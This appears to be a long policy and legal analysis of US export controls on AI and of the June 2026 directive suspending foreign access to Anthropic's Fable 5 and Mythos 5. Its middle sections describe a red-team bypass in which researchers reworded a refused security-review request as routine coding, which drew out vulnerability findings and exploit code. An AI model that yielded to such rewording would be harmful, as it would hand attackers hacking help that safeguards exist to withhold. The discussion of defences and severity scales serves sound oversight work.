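An export can take place entirely within the United States. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to India, called a deemed export. The rule covers technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program, but does not apply when the colleague is a permanent resident.

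### Letters to a single company

BIS can send a company an "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular export. One reason to do so is that the government may know something about the buyer that the seller does not. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Commerce does not make the letters public, and they often come before a published rule.

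S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July 2026 that these letters do not need formal approval from the three departments that review licence applications.

The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was the end-use control on military intelligence. To use it, BIS has to find an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but it does not have to publish the finding. The firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for the finding, but it knows of no precedent for using this ground against every foreigner.

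The other ground was a power in the 2018 act to place "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. The act mentions a letter to a company as one way to do this, but only for technologies the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. Four members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) asked Lutnick whether his department had followed the required process and, if not, what allowed the department to skip it. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

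BIS can also list a new item temporarily, in a holding category called 0Y521, while it works on a permanent entry.

| Route | What triggers it | Public? | Role of other departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry on the control list | A national-security or foreign-policy reason to control the item | Yes | They normally review the rule |
| Published end-use control | The exporter knows of a restricted use or user | Yes | They normally review the rule |
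| Interim control on an emerging technology | The technology is essential to national security | The public can comment when the government identifies the technology, but a letter can stay private | They help to identify the technology |
| "Is informed" letter on military intelligence | BIS finds an unacceptable risk | No | No formal approval needed |
| Temporary listing (0Y521) | A significant military or intelligence advantage, or a foreign-policy reason | Yes | Defense and State have to agree |

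A company that receives a letter has few ways to fight it. The EAR allow appeals of many BIS decisions, but they go to the Under Secretary. In Anthropic's case, Kessler would have had to overrule his superior, Lutnick, who had signed the letter. The 2018 act also exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge an agency's reasoning in court.

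A challenger can still argue that the government went beyond its powers or broke the Constitution. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued in a lawsuit on 23 June that the directive exceeded the 2018 act. The government lifted the directive a week later, which removed most of what the company had asked the court to undo. In August, five U.S. senators were still asking what notice, deadlines and appeals a developer could expect, and whether it could submit technical evidence.

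### Is a model's answer an export?

A developer that offers a model over the internet keeps the weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, on servers it controls. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers whether the law could cover the weights, access to the running model, or the model's answers.

Model weights fit export-control law best because sending them abroad is much like exporting software. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. But a control on weights would affect the developer's foreign employees, including some of the people needed to repair faulty safeguards, and not customers, who never receive the weights.

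Export controls are much harder to apply to remote access to a running model. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which companies have interpreted to mean that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

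The rules on deemed exports support the same conclusion. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. A customer who queries Fable 5 does not see its weights, design or source code.

The government could reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by distillation (training on its answers). The Harvard essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work back from object code to the source code, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect, because distillation may be easier and more profitable than reverse-engineering a program. But distillation takes a great many questions, so it is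 a better reason to limit bulk use than to stop a foreigner from asking a single question.

The model's answers do cross the border, and some could count as technology. If a customer in Beijing asks how to make a part for a controlled centrifuge and the model returns unpublished instructions that work, the developer may have exported technology, just as if an employee had emailed them. The EAR control only information "required" for a controlled item, so information that is merely useful for one does not qualify. The letter to Anthropic did not identify any such items.

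A ban on all foreign access would therefore have to be justified as a precaution. Rozenshtein thinks Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

Some export lawyers are more sympathetic to the government. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the argument that export controls have always covered intangible technology and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern. This is a good argument for some control over models, but it leaves open what a customer receives when the weights are not transferred. Under the existing rules, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export, although a particular answer from the model might be.

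The Harvard essay also suggests that Anthropic could have used the exemption for published software because Fable 5 was widely available. This argument is weaker, because customers could use the model but not copy it. Treating access as publication would also make it harder to argue that access released nothing.

Treating access as an export would also be hard to enforce. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, points out that inspectors normally track exports by serial number and visit buyers' premises. A hosted model has no premises to visit, users can disguise their location, and an American can forward an answer to anyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that companies that use models might also have to check whether any internal tool used by foreign staff sends requests to a controlled model without their knowledge.

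### The earlier attempt to control hacking tools

Governments had already tried to control hacking tools through the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty countries, including the United States and Britain, agree on which arms and dual-use items to control. Each country writes the controls into its own law. In December 2013 the members added items related to "intrusion software", partly because companies had sold spyware to repressive governments. The term covers software, including many exploits, that gets past a device's monitoring or protection to take data or make the device run someone else's instructions.

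The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver and operate exploits, and the technology for developing exploits, but not the exploits themselves. When BIS proposed to adopt these controls in May 2015, security researchers objected that they might need a licence to explain a flaw to a foreign software maker. Google warned that it might have to apply for tens of thousands of licences. BIS did not go ahead, and the United States went back to negotiate changes.

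In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. A researcher may therefore explain a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, even if the explanation would also help an attacker. BIS published its own version in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022. Its licence exception covers many other exports of security tools, but not if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without the owner's permission.

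Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do not fit these controls well. The software entry covers programs "specially designed" to generate, control or deliver intrusion software, and both are general-purpose models. An answer that teaches a foreign user to write an exploit comes closer to the technology entry. But the same answer would be exempt if the user were helping the maker of the vulnerable software fix the flaw, and a developer often cannot tell who is asking or why. Lutnick's letter did not rely on the intrusion-software controls.

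### The listing that nobody enforced

BIS first put model weights on the control list in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, with Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) explained. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days:

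$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{15} \times 10^{4}} = 10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 116\ \text{days}$$

The threshold was easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing they have used. But it was a poor guide to hacking ability because it did not measure what a model could do. BIS also claimed control over some weights produced abroad, and warned American cloud companies to be careful when training such models for subsidiaries of foreign firms.

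The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to GAO, Congress's audit office. Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced it would rescind the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Kessler told enforcement staff not to enforce it.

Announcing a rescission does not remove the regulation, and the law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge for themselves how much risk to take. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO to decide whether the press release was legally a rule. BIS sent a formal rescission to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

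ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June. Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both describe the rule as already rescinded by then, but BIS did not formally remove it until 19 November 2026. The administration had condemned the rule as a burden on innovation, so relying on it in June would have been awkward. ECCN 4E091 would also have done little to stop foreign customers from using a model, because it covered only weights.

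### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that removed 4E091 was mainly about chips. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced American chips could rent time on them in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from using such rentals to get round existing restrictions.

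An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is calculated by multiplying a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 AI chip rates about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

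BIS had previously treated providing computing capacity as a service outside its control. The new rule tries to cover that service by controlling the chips used to provide it. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the authority to do all of this, noting that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. The bill is evidence, but not proof, that BIS lacked this power, because Congress sometimes passes laws to settle doubts about whether an agency already has a power.

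The reasoning is even weaker for a model hosted in the United States. A data centre in Malaysia contains exported chips, which gives BIS an item to control. When a foreign customer uses a model on a server in Virginia, neither the chips nor the weights have left the country.

The rule can still affect models indirectly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that computing power also counts towards a data centre's limit when a company from outside China rents it and provides AI models to Chinese firms. If a London developer rents chips in Malaysia and sells its model to a Chinese bank, the computing it uses could count towards the Malaysian data centre's limit. This part of the rule covers supplying models as well as training new ones, but the licence requirement still applies to the chips.

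### What BIS can still do about models

Now that 4E091 is gone, developers can generally send weights to most countries without a licence. Embargoes and end-use controls still apply, and BIS can still send an "is informed" letter. Kessler told the July hearing that developers who ignored the administration's voluntary process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer might change a model to avoid a letter without testing whether the letter would be lawful. The five senators asked what legal authority the administration has for seeking such changes, and how it records them.

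The EAR also restrict the support that Americans may give foreign military-intelligence bodies, whether through shipments or services. An American company that knowingly sold model access to a Chinese military-intelligence unit could violate this restriction even if access is not an export. This is a firmer basis for controlling a hosted model, but it does not justify denying access to every foreigner.

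The Treasury can restrict some cloud services through sanctions, as it has for Russia. According to the Harvard essay, this power would be an even weaker basis for the June directive, partly because sanctions law protects the exchange of "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the 0Y521 category to publish technical thresholds for the models it is concerned about. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that helps train neural networks to analyse satellite and aerial images. Developers could use a published threshold to determine in advance whether a model was covered, which a private letter does not allow, but the threshold would not settle whether remote use is an export.

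### When others supply the same thing

Export controls are less useful when foreign buyers can get the same thing elsewhere, which export lawyers call "foreign availability". If Germany sells an equally good machine tool, an American ban mostly moves the sale to Germany. Congress accepted this point in the 2018 act's statement of policy, which describes unilateral controls as generally less effective when an item is widely available from foreign sources.

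When the government identifies emerging technologies, the act also requires it to consider their development in foreign countries, the likely effect of controls on American research, and whether controls would slow the technologies' spread. These requirements apply to the emerging-technology ground in Lutnick's letter but not to the military-intelligence ground, which has no similar test, so BIS could use the latter without considering whether China already had an equivalent model. Even for emerging technologies, the government only has to consider foreign development and can still impose a control.

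Older EAR procedures, meant mainly for listed items, set a more exact test. It requires a source outside the United States to supply something of comparable quality, in large enough quantities to make the licence requirement ineffective. Even if this test is met, the government can keep the control for national-security reasons.

Quantity matters less for open-weight models than for machine tools because anyone can copy the weights once they are online. Running a large model still takes expensive chips, though. Quality is harder to judge because a Chinese model may match an American one at finding software flaws but not at exploiting them. Whether the two models are comparable therefore depends on which ability the government is trying to control.

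The four House members asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the capability that worried him. Anthropic had named GPT-5.5, which is American and so would not count as a foreign source under the older test, even though foreigners could use it. BIS could try to restrict GPT-5.5 as well, but it could not recall a Chinese model that people had already downloaded.

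## The June 2026 directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026 and took it offline at about 10 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. Customers regained access on 1 July. The government's order and Anthropic's statements are public, but most of what is known about the decision itself comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### What Amazon's researchers found

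Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and plans to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It was also one of the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers began testing Fable 5's safeguards soon after the launch, though Fortune (2026) reported that their reason for doing so was unclear.

The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems. When the researchers reworded the request as routine programming work, it complied, and they turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by thezvi, quotes this account from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security. Anthropic had shared the report with her, and she wrote that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read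 it.

Anthropic later confirmed that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Moussouris may have been describing the same code, because developers often test a repair by checking whether an attack on the flaw still works.

Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, had mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention exploit code. The company was describing a demonstration it had seen, which may have covered only part of the report. A model can recall a published flaw from its training data but has to find a planted one by reading the code, so the number of planted flaws that Fable 5 found would be better evidence of its skill than the total.

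Officials described the finding more broadly. One told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Since Mythos 5's users did not need a jailbreak, the official probably meant that Amazon had used Fable 5 to reach abilities reserved for Mythos 5. Anthropic said its own tests showed that weaker models could give the same answers.

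### From Amazon to the Treasury

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass before it told the government. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call scheduled about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat it could pose to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent that day.

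Two people familiar with Amazon said that Jassy had also stressed his concern about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. If so, the government chose to single out Anthropic. An official told Axios that other models did not reach Mythos's level.

At least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios did not name them or report what they said, so officials may have had evidence beyond Amazon's report. Amazon would confirm only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

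### The hours before the order

An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take both models down within 90 minutes because of a "national security threat", and was given no further details. Both accounts could be true if the earlier conversations were less formal or involved different people.

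Herrera and Nolan report that Anthropic had a choice between fixing the bypass and removing the models. Anthropic had 90 minutes to train and test a new safeguard, and could not realistically complete a proper fix in that time. It was able to switch the models off, and did so that night, within five hours of receiving the order.

The deadline passed at 2:30 p.m. if the call was at 1 p.m. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and his colleagues continued to argue their case, telling officials that the bypass was simple and did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could produce the same results. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic.

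### What the letter ordered

Lutnick's letter to Amodei required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or providing it to a "foreign person" anywhere, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), News Times' reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick explained how to apply for a license and warned of civil and criminal penalties. He cited the laws he was using but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

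The government stayed silent about the letter, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June, according to a Harvard Law Review essay that identifies it as an "is informed" letter. At the July House hearing, Kessler, the head of BIS, answered questions about the order by describing the procedure for such letters, according to S&P Global. His answer comes close to official confirmation that the order was an "is informed" letter.

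Anthropic could have applied for licences and kept the models available to Americans. But it had deployed Fable 5 to what it called "hundreds of millions of people", so applying for a licence for each foreign customer was impractical.

Separating foreigners from Americans was also difficult. Anthropic already banned the use of its products from inside China, but that rule depends on a user's location, not citizenship. A French engineer working in Boston on a temporary visa might have an American address, phone number and bank card, and might use the model through her employer's account. Anthropic would have had to check the immigration status of everyone using that account. The order took effect immediately and covered the company's own foreign employees.

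Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, described the complete shutdown as Anthropic's choice. The letter did leave Anthropic a choice, because it still allowed Americans to use the models. But officials had been asking for a full withdrawal all day, so the result can hardly have surprised them.

### The earlier dispute over Mythos

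Amazon's researchers bypassed Fable 5, so the reason the order also covered Mythos 5 is less obvious. A Washington Post report, reprinted in The Spokesman-Review as *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, offers a likely explanation. Two unnamed White House officials said that the government had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organisations that would receive Mythos. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had already received access, and took days to name them. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

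One official said the Defense Department, CIA and NSA had wanted to use export controls at that point, while others in the administration considered this too drastic. A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had withheld the name and said it had quickly cut off the Korean firm. Herrera and Nolan note that other news accounts identified the firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China. The Post disclosed in its article that Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, owns the newspaper.

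Albergotti's single unnamed source said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The source may have meant the Korean firm or a separate incident. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the bypass and the export controls. Both accounts could be true, since officials may not have told the company about their suspicion.

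If these accounts are right, Amazon's report settled an argument that had begun before Fable 5 was released. They would also explain why the government chose an export control. A licence requirement lets the government decide who receives a model, though it cannot repair a classifier.

### Did the NSA test play a part?

Senator Warner made his claim about Mythos and classified systems on 11 June, the same day Jassy spoke to Bessent. This could be a coincidence. Published accounts of the order focus on the jailbreak and on who had access to Mythos, and Lutnick gave no reason in his letter.

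Some circumstantial evidence suggests that the NSA's test result influenced the order. The NSA reportedly pushed for export controls before Fable 5's release, and by Warner's account its director already knew the result. An administration official also told Axios that models at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first, so that it could make sure its national-security systems were "hardened enough". Officials who had seen a model find flaws in secret systems would have good reason to say this, but they could have reached the same view from Anthropic's public claims about Mythos, so the remark is only weak evidence.

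Defense One (2026) reported that the order also threatened some of the NSA's work with Mythos. If the agency did push for controls, it probably wanted narrower ones.

### The government's case and Anthropic's reply

On 13 June, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and was formerly the administration's AI czar, gave the fullest public account of the government's side by a named person. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises his post on X. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos's cyber abilities. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused because he did not consider the bypass serious. Sacks said the government then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted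 to lift it once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He argued that the company had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly dismiss a bypass that let people use such a weapon. The challenge is fair because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public over its hacking abilities. But the argument assumes that the bypass gave users those abilities, which Anthropic denied.

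Sacks said he believed his account was true after talking with people "inside and outside government". He did not claim to have heard Amodei refuse, so his post is good evidence of what officials were saying that weekend but weaker evidence of what Amodei told them.

Unnamed officials were harsher. A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" and said its response had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). Another said the company had released Fable 5 knowing that it could be jailbroken (Axios, *They screwed us*, 2026). Anthropic had acknowledged this possibility at launch. It argued that no developer could prevent every jailbreak, and that requiring developers to do so would halt almost all releases of new frontier models.

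| Point in dispute | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before release | Anthropic did not honour the executive order of 2 June | It had explicit approval to release Fable 5 |
| First threat of export controls | Weeks earlier, over access to Mythos | 12 June, after Amazon's report |
| Response to the warning | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
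| Urgency | Officials asked for experts on Friday morning, but they did not arrive until Sunday night | Senior technical staff met officials by video throughout the weekend |
| Seriousness | The bypass gave access to dangerous cyber abilities | It produced minor findings that other models could match |

The complaint about the executive order is the easiest to test. Trump had signed the order a week before the release, and it gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to decide how to identify models that needed extra scrutiny. Because that procedure did not yet exist, Anthropic could not have failed to follow it, although it might have ignored informal requests.

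Anthropic's claim about approval also needs more evidence. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that the government "did not object", which is weaker than "explicit approval". A dated message from an official would show whether the government approved the release.

The dispute over whether Amodei refused may be partly about what counts as a refusal. Anthropic's statement shows that the company considered the bypass minor and opposed a recall. An official who had asked for immediate withdrawal could reasonably call that a refusal, while Anthropic could just as reasonably say it was willing to repair the safeguard and objected only to removing the model.

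Kessler gave the most official defence of the directive at the July hearing. He said it "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risks of spreading the model. When lawmakers pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and pointed to CAISI.

S&P Global's account of his testimony does not say whether CAISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards or tried Amazon's technique before Lutnick sent the letter. About a day passed between Jassy's call to Bessent and the letter, which was long enough to repeat a few of Amazon's prompts but probably too short for a thorough test. The government could have relied on earlier assessments of Mythos, but these would have measured the underlying model's abilities, not how much of them the bypass made available.

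### Talks and partial release

Anthropic sent technical staff to the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. Axios reported that officials expected Logan Graham, Dave Orr and Nicholas Carlini, and that further meetings were planned at the CIA and with the White House science adviser. Herrera and Nolan reported that the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday.

Press accounts suggested that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass, which Anthropic said was probably impossible. A White House official described more achievable conditions to the Post, saying Anthropic had to account for everyone who had received Mythos and strengthen Fable 5's protections against jailbreaks. On 18 June Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that would include a shared way to judge how serious future jailbreaks are.

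On 26 June, Lutnick partly lifted the restrictions in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide the model to the organisations listed in an annex. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

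Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had assessed "diversion risks", the chance that the model would reach people it was not meant for. This helps explain why Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards. Officials could approve a list of users for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5, a consumer product.

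The government lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 was still available only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for the other Glasswing partners. The government therefore kept some influence over who got Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

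### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise and block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The 99% figure applies to one known technique. A new bypass might work much more often, just as a lock that resists one lockpick may open with another. Repeated attempts matter too. If exactly 1% of attempts succeeded, and each was independent of the others, a user would have about an even chance of at least one success after 69 tries:

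$$1 - 0.99^{69} \approx 0.50$$

The actual chance should be lower, because Anthropic claims a rate above 99% and monitors accounts for misuse. A user who sends dozens of suspicious requests is also easier to catch than one who succeeds on the first attempt.

The classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not give a rate for these false alarms in its announcement. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and was refusing basic biology questions, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would go to Opus 4.8 and promised to reduce the false alarms.

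It is unclear how much security the classifier added. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon's researchers. If that is right, blocking the technique on Fable 5 sends the request to Opus 4.8, which can do the same work but might still refuse. Officials feared that the technique could also have drawn out abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, in which case the classifier would do more good.

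Anthropic says the CAISI researchers who praised its safeguards had tested both the original and the new versions. If their praise covers the original safeguards, it weakens the government's case that Fable 5 was too poorly protected to stay online. But Anthropic did not say when CAISI ran the tests. If CAISI ran them after 12 June, officials could not have considered the results when they issued the order.

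### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic announced four commitments when the controls ended:

- It will give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and staff to help with testing.
- It will tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its new safeguards for testing.
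- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic gave no deadlines or amounts. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick confirmed Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but Axios noted that he did not elaborate. The public therefore cannot tell which promises the government required and which Anthropic volunteered. Anthropic's announcement also does not mention the reported demand for a full account of who had received Mythos.

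Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Under the draft, severity depends on how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could learn the technique. Officials had no agreed scale of this kind on 12 June.

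### What the evidence could justify

The government had good reason to take the report seriously. It came from Amazon, which had a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, and Anthropic had warned about the underlying model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argued that if Fable 5's safeguards were easy to bypass, the risks could be large enough to prompt intervention in other technologies. Officials also could not know on Friday whether Amazon had found an isolated gap or the first sign of a wider one. UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak that same week.

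That uncertainty could justify asking Anthropic to repair the safeguard, and perhaps to suspend Fable 5 for a few days while CAISI tried the technique on other tasks. Anthropic could also have searched its records for signs that anyone else had used the technique. The company kept customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days, and the model had been public for only three days, so the records would have gone back to its release.

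The reported evidence is a much weaker basis for an open-ended order covering every foreign national. Amazon's report did not show that users in Canada or Japan were more dangerous than users in Texas, or that Mythos 5's vetted partners were misusing it. The suspicions about the Korean telecommunications company, whose access Anthropic had already cut off, could have justified an audit of the Mythos list and a licence requirement for particular recipients.

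Officials may have had secret evidence that would justify stronger action, including the NSA result or information from the other companies that called. If so, they could have shared it with a few cleared people at Anthropic, which said the government had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow bypass. They could also have run Amazon's test material through GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 before sending the letter. That would probably have taken a few hours, and it would have shown whether the bypass gave users anything they could not already get.

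## Whether other models can reproduce what a jailbreak obtained

Anthropic eventually ran this comparison itself and announced on 30 June that weaker models could produce the same results Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5. If that is right, the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not already get. Others had also claimed during the suspension that the results were reproducible, but they did not all mean the same thing.

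### What it means to reproduce a jailbreak

A jailbreak that works once could fail on the next ten attempts on the same model, because models vary their answers. Anthropic evidently could repeat Amazon's technique many times, since it later measured how often its new classifier blocked the technique. Anthropic did not disclose how often the technique had worked on the original Fable 5.

A jailbreak technique may also get past the safeguards of other models. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, treats this as a sign of severity. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak up to ten points, four of which depend on how many developers and models it affects. If a technique works on five companies' models, all five companies need to fix it, and an attacker has more models to choose from.

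In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic claimed that other public models could find the same flaws "without requiring a bypass", that is, without a jailbreak. Wright (2026) quoted the statement in *Cybersecurity Experts Are Baffled by Trump’s Ban of Anthropic’s New AI Models*.

A jailbreak is more serious if it also works on other models, and less serious if other models give the same output when simply asked. The flyingpenguin blog post *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics* confused the two cases when it argued that the controls made no sense because "the identical bypass works on GPT-5.5". A bypass is needed only if GPT-5.5 normally refuses the request. If it did, and rewording the request got round the refusal, then OpenAI's safeguard was faulty too, and officials could have used that as a reason to restrict both models.

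### What Anthropic tested

Anthropic compared the models on two tasks. The first was to identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic said "many less capable models" could find them, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model. The second was to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could do this, and it named eight: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and five of its own, from the small Haiku 4.5 up to Opus 4.8.

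The Haiku 4.5 result is the weaker of the two because Anthropic said only that the model could produce the demonstration, not whether it had found the vulnerabilities. A small model may be able to write an exploit for a flaw that someone has described to it without being able to find the flaw itself.

Anthropic also did not disclose the prompts, the number of attempts, the cost, or which tools the models had. It did not say whether the vulnerabilities were published ones or had been planted by Amazon's researchers. It said the models "could" do the tasks, which would be true whether a model succeeded on every attempt or once in twenty.

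No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the test. Dozens of security experts signed an open letter on 15 June claiming that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi could reproduce the results, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. But Katie Moussouris, who had read Amazon's report, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that her colleagues had not yet read it. They could not have run the same test without the report, so their claim probably came from Anthropic's statement and their own experience with these models.

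Moussouris, who had better grounds for an opinion, wrote in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that other frontier models "would find the same bugs". She did not describe running the models herself, so this is an expert's prediction.

Other commentators overstated how thorough the checking was. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* said CAISI had verified that the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, but Anthropic had claimed only that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and thought them very strong. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agreed with Anthropic that the jailbreak was minor, but admitted to "very limited knowledge of the specifics".

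Amazon's report may hold the best evidence. According to Moussouris, the researchers gave the same code to Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. Their results could show whether Fable 5 did any better than Opus after they bypassed its safeguards, but she did not report each model's results separately.

Anthropic's claim is still fairly believable. The company said it had reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government, and either could easily have checked the claim by running the same code through GPT-5.5. The tasks also sound easy, since finding a few flaws in supplied code is well within the abilities UK AISI had measured in several of these models.

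### Putting a number on capability gain

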